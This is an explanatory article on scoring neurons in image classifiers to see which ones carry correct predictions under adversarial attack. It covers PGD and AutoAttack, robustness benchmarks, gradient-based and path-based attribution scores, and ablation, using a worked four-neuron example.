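# Which neurons carry a network's correct predictions under adversarial attack

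## Neurons, adversarial examples and what it means to carry a prediction

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a neural network's input that makes the network give a wrong answer. The best-studied attacks are on images. For example, a network may correctly classify a photograph of a cat, then label it a dog after someone alters it by an amount most people would not notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave an early account of the effect in deep networks. More than a decade of work has made the effect weaker but has not eliminated it.

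Since about 2018, some researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. They score each internal unit, or neuron, by how much it contributes to correct answers. They then use these scores to try to identify which neurons an attack suppresses, which it exploits, and which could restore the correct answer. Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers.

### How a classifier reaches its answer

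A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before it and usually puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that image. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, a "neuron" in this literature is a channel: one small filter that slides across the image and produces a grid of values, high wherever its pattern occurs. To get a single number per channel, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations*, average the grid over its height $H$ and width $W$:

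$$\varphi_n(x) = \frac{1}{H \times W}\sum_{h,w} A_n(x)_{h,w}$$

The last layer turns activations into logits, one raw score for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A toy network makes this concrete. Suppose that four neurons, h1 to h4, feed the logits of two classes, A and B, and that A is the right answer. The weights from the four neurons to A are 2, 0.5, −1 and −1; the weights to B are −1, 0.5, 2 and 3. On a benign image, one that nobody has altered, the activations are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. The logits follow by multiplication and addition:

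$$z_A = 2(2) + 0.5(1) - 1(0.5) - 1(0) = 4.0$$
$$z_B = -1(2) + 0.5(1) + 2(0.5) + 3(0) = -0.5$$

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the network's confidence in a class is the probability of that class. Here the network has 98.9% confidence in A. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, which here is 4.0 − (−0.5) = 4.5. The prediction is right whenever the margin is positive.

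Confidence and margin agree on which class wins, but they behave differently when confidence is near 100%. Multiplying every logit in the toy network by ten changes no predictions, but it raises the margin to 45, while confidence can only rise from 98.9% towards 100%. Once confidence is that close to its maximum, it hardly responds to changes inside the network.

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. If h1 rises by 0.1, A's logit rises by 0.2 and B's falls by 0.1, so the margin grows by 0.3 and its gradient with respect to h1 is 3. The same calculation gives 0 for h2, −3 for h3 and −4 for h4. In a deep network, backpropagation computes these gradients in a single pass from the output to the input. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to reduce errors, an attacker uses gradients with respect to the pixels to increase them, and several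 of the neuron-scoring methods use gradients with respect to activations between the input and output.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that lies close to a correctly classified one and that the network gets wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, fixes what counts as close. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, if a network with class scores $g_k$ correctly assigns image $x$ to class $c$, an adversarial example is any valid image $z$ with

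$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, z) \leq \epsilon$$

The distance $d$ is usually a norm of the difference between the two images. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. CIFAR-10, the standard test set in this field, contains colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels and stored as 3,072 numbers. The usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. A limit on the l2 norm bounds the overall length of the change, so a large change to one number leaves less room to change the others.

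Researchers still disagree about why such a small change is enough. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. For example, suppose a neuron sums 3,072 inputs with weights of typical size 0.01. If the attacker shifts each input by 8/255 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the sum increases by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although no pixel has changed much.

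*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation. It estimates the dimension of the set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence at about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of a class have a dimension of about 10 by the same measure. A set with nearly as many dimensions as image space passes close to every image in that space, so a small change to any cat image should be enough to make the network classify it as a dog. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause. Neither explanation identifies the neurons through which the change to the image affects the prediction.

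The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied as the strongest attack available to someone who uses only gradients. It starts from the image, often with a little random noise, and computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to every pixel. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which grows as confidence in the true class $y$ falls. The attack moves each pixel a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats:

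$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $\Pi$ is the pulling back and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes. The same loop serves as a defence. In adversarial training, the designer attacks the training images as training proceeds and teaches the network the right labels for the attacked versions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, take ten PGD steps of 2/255 each for this purpose.

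PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein traced some failures to the fixed step size and others to the saturation of confidence described above. When $p_y$ is close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero and gives the attack no useful direction. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, they found that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, made the attack work much better. Near-zero gradients can also affect a neuron score based on the gradient of confidence.

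Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a scale-invariant ratio of logit differences. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 images and uses only the network's outputs, so a defence that only makes the gradients uninformative does not protect against it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, and for 13 of them the measured robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had claimed. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

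Defences that do something unusual inside the network need more than the minimal test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it, and constrained only by the perturbation budget and the rest of the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, though each had come with some attempt at an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

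### How robust the best networks are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes a mistake. Nobody can search every perturbation, so in practice it is measured as the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is only an upper bound, since a better attack may turn up later. Some papers on neuron scores instead report a defence success rate. They take adversarial examples that already fool the network and measure the share it classifies correctly once the defence is in place. This test is much easier if the attacker made the examples without taking the defence into account, and a network with a high defence success rate can still have low robust accuracy.

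RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores defended networks with AutoAttack and records stronger attacks where they exist. On 2 April 2026, its best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the l-infinity budget of 8/255 was 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network adversarially with 300 million additional synthetic images, and it classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network against their own strongest attacks, and RobustBench lists the entry from their paper at 44.04%.

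Progress has been slow lately, at least on this list. Bunzel (2026) counts 98 defended networks on it in *VanillaBench*, published from 2018 to 2024. The ten most robust networks are on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that accuracy under attack will plateau near 90%. From a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that people also level off near 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like what they are labeled as.

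Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, at 75.28%, and the difference matters for defenses that intervene on neurons. That network is the leader with an added operator from *MeanSparse* (2024), which replaces activations close to their average with the average. Under AutoAttack, the operator appears to add about 1.5 percentage points. RobustBench also records a stronger attack, which uses a smooth approximation of the operator to compute gradients. Under that attack, the figure drops to 73.10%, slightly below the same network without the operator. A second network on the list shows the same reversal. It scores 71.07% without the operator, but with it scores 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the stronger attack. *MeanSparse* reported that a significant gain remained under its own adaptive attack, which was tested on a smaller network.

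### The toy network under attack

In the four-neuron example, an attacker now alters the image within the budget, and the activations move from 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 to 1, 1, 1.6 and 0.5. The logit for A falls to 0.4 and the logit for B rises to 4.2. The margin is now −3.8, and the network has 97.8% confidence in B, slightly less than it had in the correct answer, A, before the attack.

Because the last layer is linear, the fall in the margin splits exactly into one part for each neuron. A neuron's part is the change in its activation times the difference between its weight to A and its weight to B. For h1 that is −1 × (2 − (−1)) = −3.0.

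| Neuron | Weight to A | Weight to B | Benign activation | Attacked activation | Change | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | +1.1 | −3.3 |
| h4 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Total | | | | | | −8.3 |

The changes total −8.3, taking the margin from 4.5 to −3.8. Lost support for A, through h1, accounts for 36% of the fall. New support for B accounts for the rest, with 40% of the fall coming through h3 and 24% through h4. The distance a neuron moves is a poor guide to how much it lowers the margin. h4 moves half as far as h1 but lowers the margin two thirds as much, because its weights for the two classes differ more.

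### What "carry" can mean

This calculation requires activations from both the benign and the attacked image. A defender usually has only the attacked image and does not know the correct class. Most methods therefore score neurons beforehand on benign images, where the network's prediction is normally correct and the score refers to the right class. Chen and colleagues, for instance, rank the neurons in a layer by neuron influence (the gradient of the class's confidence with respect to a neuron's activation, times that activation), then try to undo attacks by altering each new image so as to strengthen the neurons at the top of the ranking and weaken those at the bottom. This assumes that a ranking from benign inputs still describes the neurons' roles after an attack has shifted their activations. The toy network gives some reason for caution, because h4 outputs zero on the benign image and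 contributes nothing to the prediction, yet a quarter of the attack's effect passes through it.

Whether the assumption is sound depends on what it means for a neuron to carry a correct prediction. Researchers describe neurons as "important" or say that they "contribute", and these words cover at least four different claims.

The weakest sense of "carrying" a prediction is correlation, where the neuron tends to be active when the network is right or when the image shows the relevant class. Such a neuron may have no effect on the decision. If h2 responded to every picture of class A, it would look like an excellent detector of A, but it would still add the same 0.5 to both logits on the benign image.

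A neuron is necessary if the correct prediction fails, or at least weakens, without it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means fixing the neuron's signal at zero or at its average. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) measure how necessary each neuron is to a class by masking one neuron at a time and recording the average drop in the class's logit over images of that class. But if two neurons supply the same evidence, the network may still predict correctly when either one is removed and fail only when both are, so testing them one at a time would show neither to be necessary.

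A neuron, or a group of neurons, is sufficient to restore a prediction if returning it to its benign state corrects the network's answer on the attacked image while the rest of the network stays as the attack left it. A looser version keeps the chosen neurons as they are and silences the others. Kulkarni and Weng's defence does roughly this, keeping the neurons most important to the class the network provisionally predicts and masking the rest. A neuron that is necessary on benign images may not be sufficient under attack, because it may be unable to outweigh several others that now support the wrong class.

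An attack exploits a neuron when it uses the neuron to push the network towards the wrong class. In the toy network, the attack exploits h3 and h4 by raising their activations, and it suppresses h1. Exploited neurons matter even though they do not support the correct prediction, because a repair that ignores them may leave most of the damage in place. Observing them directly requires attacked inputs, since a ranking from benign inputs can at best predict which neurons an attack would exploit.

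The four properties need different experiments, and a gradient alone establishes none of them. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change in one activation with everything else held fixed. In the last layer of the toy network it also holds for large changes, because the logits are linear in the activations, so a gradient of 3 for the margin stays 3 however far h1 moves. In earlier layers of a real network, the gradient changes as the activations do, and an attack that triples one activation while halving another may take the network well outside the region where the gradient computed on the benign input is accurate.

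## Scoring neurons by gradients on benign inputs

Gradients take little compute, and a defender can calculate them on ordinary images without having seen an attack, so they have been the usual starting point for neuron scores. The scores differ in which output they differentiate, whether they multiply the gradient by the activation, and which inputs they average over. These choices affect which neurons rank highest.

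### Neuron influence

Chen and colleagues start from a benign image that the network classifies correctly. They take the network's confidence $y_c$ in the class it predicts, differentiate it with respect to the channel average $\varphi_n(x)$, and multiply the result by that average:

$$\sigma_n = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \varphi_n(x)} \cdot \varphi_n(x)$$

The gradient is the change in the network's confidence per unit of a neuron's activation. Multiplying the gradient by the activation therefore estimates how much confidence the network would lose if the activation were set to zero. The estimate is exact if confidence depends linearly on the activation, but it can be far off otherwise.

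The last step is to sort the layer's neurons by influence, from highest to lowest. The top $k_1$ are called front neurons, the bottom $k_2$ tail neurons, and the others remaining neurons. Chen and colleagues set both numbers to 5 in most experiments. On CIFAR-10, the scored layer of their VGG19 network has 512 neurons, so front and tail neurons together make up about 2% of it.

They describe tail neurons as the least relevant to the class, which is a little misleading. The ranking keeps the sign of the score, so the tail contains the neurons with the most negative influence on the predicted class. Neurons that are irrelevant in the ordinary sense have scores near zero and are usually among the remaining neurons.

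The method scores a single layer, typically the one between the convolutional layers and the dense layers that produce the class scores. In VGG19 this is the flatten layer, which puts the outputs of the last convolutional block into one list. In MobileNetV1 it is the global average pooling layer, where the network itself averages each channel. Chen and colleagues argue that features at this depth combine pixel-level and more abstract information. The defence they built on the scores worked better as they used deeper layers, up to this one, and then levelled off.

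This position also makes the gradient easy to define. A global average pooling layer passes on only the averages, so a change in an average can affect the output in only one way. Earlier in the network, the next layer takes in the whole grid, and many different changes to the grid produce the same change in its average. The gradient then depends on a convention for spreading that change over the grid's positions.

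The defence needs few benign images. It corrected about 82% of 1,000 adversarial examples when it had ten images to score, and about 95% when it had 300. Each image supplies its own list of front and tail neurons, and the lists are not averaged.

### The scores on the four-neuron network

On the benign image, the activations of h1 to h4 are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying them by the weights to A gives each neuron's influence on A's logit: 4, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. These add up to the logit, 4.0, because the last layer is linear and has no constant term.

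Neuron influence uses confidence instead of the logit, so the softmax enters the gradient. For a class $c$ with probability $p_c$ and logit $z_c$,

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \varphi_n} = p_c(1-p_c)\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial \varphi_n} - \sum_{j \neq c} q_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial \varphi_n}\right), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}$$

The bracket is the neuron's effect on the predicted class minus its average effect on the rival classes, weighted by each rival's probability. With two classes, the bracket is the gradient of the margin, which is 3, 0, −3 and −4 for the four neurons. The factor in front is 0.989 × 0.011, or about 0.0109. Multiplying the bracket by this factor and by each neuron's activation gives influences of about 0.065, 0, −0.016 and 0.

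| Score on the benign image | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation, logit of A | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Gradient × activation, confidence in A (neuron influence) | 0.065 | 0 | −0.016 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Gradient × activation, margin | 6 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Gradient alone, margin | 3 | 0 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| Effect of the attack on the margin, for comparison | −3.0 | 0 | −3.3 | −2.0 | −8.3 |

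Confidence has an advantage over a single logit because it takes rival classes into account. Neuron h2 supports both classes equally, so it scores zero on confidence and on the margin, but its score on A's logit is the second highest.

h4, which is silent on the benign image, also scores zero wherever the activation is a factor, although the attack makes use of it. Someone who picked one front neuron and one tail neuron from the influence scores would choose h1 and h3, and would have no way of telling h4 from the harmless h2. In this case the omission is affordable: returning only h1 and h3 to their benign values brings the margin back to 2.5, and the network answers A again. If the attack had pushed h4 above 1.125, the same repair would have failed. Neurons that are almost silent on benign images have the same problem in a milder form.

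Using confidence also has a drawback, because even neurons that the prediction depends on score close to zero when the network is almost certain. The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.25 when the network is evenly split between two classes, and it shrinks towards zero as $p_c$ approaches 1. The same saturation can stall PGD. Multiplying all the logits in the example by ten reduces the influence of h1 from 0.065 to about 10⁻¹⁸. Single-precision arithmetic cannot resolve differences that small in a probability close to 1.

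Saturation multiplies every neuron's score for a given image by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking within that image until rounding errors dominate. Chen and colleagues rank neurons separately for each image, which largely avoids the problem.

Averaging over several images doesn't avoid this effect. Suppose a second benign image of class A produces activations of 0.5, 1, 0.4 and 0. The margin is only 0.3, and the network has 57% confidence in A. The influence of h1 is 0.367, more than five times its influence on the first image, although h1 is only a quarter as active. When the two images are averaged, 85% of h1's score comes from the second, on which the network is close to guessing. If the margin is used instead of confidence, 80% comes from the first, on which the network is sure. This weighting isn't necessarily bad for studying attacks, since images with small margins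 are often the easiest to push over the boundary. But it is a side effect of the softmax, and readers may assume the averaged scores describe typical images of the class.

A neuron's influence also depends on which class the score uses. Chen and colleagues describe neuron influence as guided by the correct label, but their formula uses the predicted one. The two labels are the same on a correctly classified benign image. On the attacked image from the example, the network predicts B, and the influences of h1 to h4 on its confidence in B are about −0.064, 0, 0.103 and 0.043, so h3 is now the front neuron and h1 ranks last. Their influences on confidence in the correct class, A, are the same numbers with opposite signs. Between the benign and the attacked image, the influence of h1 therefore drops from 0.065 to −0.064 if the score uses the predicted class, but hardly changes if it uses A throughout.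 Part of any shift in influence under attack can thus come from the change of label.

### Leaving out the activation

The zero score of h4 comes from the multiplication by its activation. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, leave the activation out. They split the network at a chosen layer into a first part $h$, which turns the image into activations $z$, and a second part $g$, which turns the activations into an output. The internal influence of neuron $j$ is the gradient of that output, averaged over a distribution of inputs $P$:

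$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

The user chooses the distribution, which can be one image, all images of cats, or the whole dataset, and the output, which can be the score of one class or the difference between the scores of two. For instance, Leino and colleagues looked for the channel in a middle layer of the VGG16 network that most raises the score of "sports car" relative to "convertible". In most of their images, the part that activated this channel included the car's roof.

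For the margin on the single benign image, internal influence gives scores of 3, 0, −3 and −4 in the four-neuron network. h4 has the largest score in magnitude, which correctly indicates that activating it would greatly reduce the margin. But h4 would get the same score even if no permitted change to the image could activate it, because the score doesn't measure how much a neuron's activation can change.

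Leino and colleagues derive their formula from a few requirements and prove that no other formula meets them. In a linear model, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. Two functions with the same gradient on all inputs in the distribution must have the same influence. A mixture of distributions must give the corresponding mixture of influences. Two more requirements extend the result from inputs to internal neurons.

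The requirement about equal gradients matters most here. It is meant to keep the score from depending on how the network behaves far from realistic inputs, because Leino and colleagues regard that behavior as unpredictable. This is sensible for explaining ordinary predictions. However, an attack often works by putting the network into states that benign images do not produce, and a score that meets this requirement on benign images cannot depend on the gradients in those states.

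Their main test measured whether the highest-scoring neurons could recognise a class on their own. They kept the neurons with the most positive and most negative average influence on the class, from a VGG16 layer of 4,096, and set the rest to zero. The share of chainsaw pictures that the network recognised rose from 14% to 71%, compared with 21% when the neurons were chosen by average activation. For pelicans, the share rose from 65% to 95% with influence and to 79% with activation. As few as 1% of the neurons, chosen by influence, were enough to match the original network, while selection by activation needed at least half.

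Leino and colleagues searched for the numbers of neurons that gave the best recognition rates, so the figures are best cases, including those for selection by activation. They also found that ranking neurons once for a whole class worked nearly as well as ranking them anew for each image. This supports using a fixed ranking from benign images on new benign images, but it leaves open whether the ranking is still useful on attacked ones.

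### Adding up gradients along a path

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) objected that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If a neuron's activation is −1 and the network's output equals that activation, the gradient is +1, although the neuron lowered the output from 0 to −1. Multiplying by the activation corrects the sign here, but they argued that this product also gives wrong results in networks with nonlinear functions.

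Saturation is one reason. Suppose an input $x$ feeds a neuron $y = 2x$ and the output is $\min(y, 1)$, which stops rising once $y$ reaches 1. (The paper prints max, but the example only works with min.) When $x$ is 1, $y$ is 2 and the gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero even though the whole output came through it. The product can also be too large. If the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y$ is 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the score is 1.1, but the output is only 0.1.

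Their solution, conductance, builds on integrated gradients, a method for dividing a prediction among the pixels of an image. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and fades in the real image $x$ in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient of the output $F$ for each pixel and multiplies it by the change in that pixel. The sum over all the steps is the pixel's share. Conductance measures how much of this credit passes through a given neuron:

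$$\mathrm{Cond}_n(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \varphi_n}\cdot\frac{\partial \varphi_n}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Both gradients are taken at the partly faded-in image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. In the example with the capped output, the neuron gets credit only while $y$ rises from 0 to 1, so its conductance is 1, the correct value. In the overshooting example, conductance is 0.1.

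The conductances of a layer's neurons add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output on the image and on the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this property completeness. Neuron influence and internal influence do not satisfy it in general. Leino and colleagues replied that they saw no reason to require it. In their view, measuring how sensitive an output is to a neuron is different from dividing the output among neurons, and even in game theory, some accepted ways of dividing power among voters give shares that do not add up to the total.

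Both views have merit for studying attacks. A defender needs scores that sum to the margin to measure how much of it a neuron currently supplies, and something closer to a sensitivity to estimate what would happen if the neuron's activation changed.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that conductance is the same thing as integrated gradients applied directly to a hidden layer. The argument takes one step. Inside the integral, the sum over pixels of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial\varphi_n/\partial x_i$ is, by the chain rule, just the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path. Nobody needs to compute the gradient of a neuron with respect to the pixels. It is enough to record the activation at each of $K$ steps:

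$$\mathrm{Cond}_n(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial \varphi_n}\left(\varphi_n(x^{(k)}) - \varphi_n(x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

In the four-neuron network, suppose the black image leaves all four neurons at zero and their activations grow in proportion as the image fades in. Confidence in A then rises from 50% to 98.9%. The conductances are about 0.652, 0, −0.163 and 0, which add up to the rise of 0.489. Each nonzero conductance is ten times the corresponding neuron influence, because most of it comes from the part of the path where confidence in A is still low.

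h4 still gets nothing. A neuron whose activation never changes along the path has zero conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues list as one of the method's desirable properties. A different baseline would change this. With the attacked image as the baseline and the margin as the output, the conductances are 3.0, 0, 3.3 and 2.0, exactly what each neuron lost to the attack. But a defender who has only benign images cannot compute them.

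### Costs and early tests of path-based scores

Scoring neurons along a path takes one gradient per step, while neuron influence takes only one in total. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues measured 564 seconds for ten steps and 1,083 seconds for a hundred. Multiplying a single gradient by the neuron's change from the baseline took 14 seconds on the same task. They noted that better batching would narrow the gap.

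*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses conductance to guide an attack. It estimates that the original formula needs nearly a million gradient computations per step, and replaces it with an approximation that multiplies the neuron's total change in activation by its average gradient along the path. This is accurate if the gradient and the speed at which the activation changes are uncorrelated. The rearrangement by Shrikumar and colleagues doesn't need that assumption and takes only one gradient per step, so the approximation appears to save little computation. The approximation can also give wrong scores. A neuron that switches on only at the end of the path, when confidence has already levelled off, has almost no conductance, but the approximation multiplies its full activation by gradients from the part of the path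 where it was off.

The path is a choice, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of such methods, notes that different paths can divide the same output differently. It treats this as a result of posing a question with too few constraints, not necessarily as an error. In the four-neuron network, half of the rise in confidence occurs in the first 24% of the path, so half of the credit comes from versions of the image at least three quarters faded. No training image looks like that, and the network's gradients there may have little to do with how it handles normal images.

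Scoring logits instead of probabilities fixes the softmax part of the problem with less computation. Shrikumar and colleagues did this explicitly to avoid saturation. They also subtracted each neuron's average contribution over all classes, so that neurons like h2 wouldn't get credit for raising every class equally. In the four-neuron network this gives 3, 0, −0.75 and 0, half the scores on the margin. Dhamdhere and colleagues also used the logit when they tested conductance on images. Logits don't help with saturation inside the network, as in the example with the capped output, so the path is still needed there.

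The early tests don't show a clear winner. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 ImageNet pictures and a network with 5,484 filters, and switched off one filter at a time to see how far the logit of the predicted class dropped. They compared these drops with each score:

| Score | Correlation with the drop in the logit | Accuracy of a classifier built on 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
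| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation predicted the drops best. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because the product estimates something close to the effect of switching off one filter. On a second network, which classified the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation was 0.99 for the product, 0.88 for conductance and −0.43 for internal influence, so higher internal influence tended to go with smaller drops.

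The last two columns come from a different test. For groups of five ImageNet classes, Dhamdhere and colleagues picked the filters with the highest scores and trained a linear classifier on only those filters. Conductance was clearly ahead with five filters, but its lead shrank to about three points with twenty. This is evidence that high-conductance filters carry information about the class, but it doesn't show that the original network relies on them.

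The better evidence for that is the number of filters that had to be removed to change a prediction. Switching off the filters with the highest conductance changed the prediction after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. The paper gives no such count for gradient times activation, the most relevant comparison for neuron influence.

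Shrikumar and colleagues switched off a tenth of the neurons in a layer together and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for the path-based score with ten steps and 255.3 for a single gradient times the change from the baseline. The extra computation did not reduce the error, but they warned against generalising from this because saturation may matter more elsewhere. DeepLIFT had the lowest error, 145.7. This older method compares each neuron with its value on a reference image and passes the differences back through the network by fixed rules. It was about as fast as a single gradient, but it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

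### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work is mostly on language models, where a neuron is a single unit inside a transformer layer instead of an image channel. Comparisons in this work measure how well scores identify neurons that matter in normal operation, but they do not show how reliable a ranking remains after an attack changes the activations.

The most direct comparison is in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which groups neurons into communities and measures what it calls their coverage. The first 10,000 communities reached 9.94% coverage with activation times gradient as the score, 6.31% with the gradient alone, and 2.72% with activation alone. Both factors therefore contributed, the gradient more than activation, which agrees with activation's weak results in the 2018 image experiments.

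The same comparison gives some reason to doubt that saturation matters much in practice. The best score used the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, which also shrinks as the model becomes sure. Using the margin, which doesn't have this problem, lowered coverage to 8.74%. But the scores ignored the sign of the gradient, so the result is little evidence about separating front neurons from tail neurons.

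*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) avoids gradients because they can be noisy and depend on the choice of target. It instead multiplies a neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights. A score of this kind did poorly in the community study, with 2.74% coverage, barely better than activation alone. The tasks differ, so the two results don't strictly conflict. A score based on the size of the weights also has no sign, so it could not distinguish h1, which supports A, from h3, which opposes it.

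Other papers consider integrating gradients along a path instead of computing them at a single point. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) criticises single-point activation times gradient for fluctuating, and discusses integrated gradients on hidden neurons as an alternative. It also found that contributions to the top logit alone were enough for an accurate reconstruction. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses integrated gradients because of saturation, and *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses them to track how the predicted probability changes as a neuron moves from its baseline activation to its actual one.

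*NeurFlow* (2025) maps the connections between groups of neurons. In its tests, integrated gradients produced higher correlations than simple gradients and several other methods, and did about as well as Gradient SHAP, a similar method. This supports using gradients along a path rather than a single gradient to map these connections, although Shrikumar and colleagues found that the two approaches tied on handwritten digits.

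All of these scores treat neurons one at a time. In 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed scoring sets of neurons across successive layers of a vision transformer by their combined contribution to the output. Joint scores could matter for attacks that spread their effect over many neurons, because a sum of separate gradients misses effects that appear only when several neurons change together.

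## Scoring neurons by removing them

Another way to measure what a neuron contributes is to remove it, run the network again and see what changes. This measures the effect of a large change directly, while a gradient can only extrapolate it, and it works with measures such as accuracy that have no useful gradient. But it takes more computation, because each removal needs a new run, and the result depends on what value replaces the neuron's output.

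### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest method removes one neuron at a time. Let $N$ be the set of all neurons and $V$ a measure of the network's performance, such as the margin on one image or the accuracy over many. A neuron's leave-one-out score is the performance lost without it:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Kulkarni and Weng use a score of this kind to test how necessary a neuron is to a class, with the class's logit as $V$.

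In the four-neuron network, setting h1 to zero on the benign image lowers the margin from 4.5 to −1.5 and changes the prediction from A to B, so the correct prediction depends on h1. Zeroing h3 raises the margin to 6.0, and zeroing h2 or h4 leaves it unchanged. On the attacked image, h3 is the only neuron whose removal makes the network predict A again, raising the margin from −3.8 to +1.0. Because the last layer is linear, these scores equal the gradient of the margin times the activation.

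Zeroing h3 corrects the prediction because it removes both the attack's change to h3 and the support h3 gave B before the attack. Returning h3 to its benign value of 0.5 would leave the margin at −0.5, which is still wrong. So removing a neuron can correct a prediction even when restoring it to its benign value cannot.

### What to put in a removed neuron's place

Every neuron passes a number to the next layer, so removing a neuron means setting that number to a chosen value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zero usually lies outside what a network encountered in training, unless the training switched parts off at random. The main alternatives are the neuron's average over a set of inputs and its value on another input (resampling). *Optimal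 ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that does the least damage, and *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) uses the neuron's most common value.

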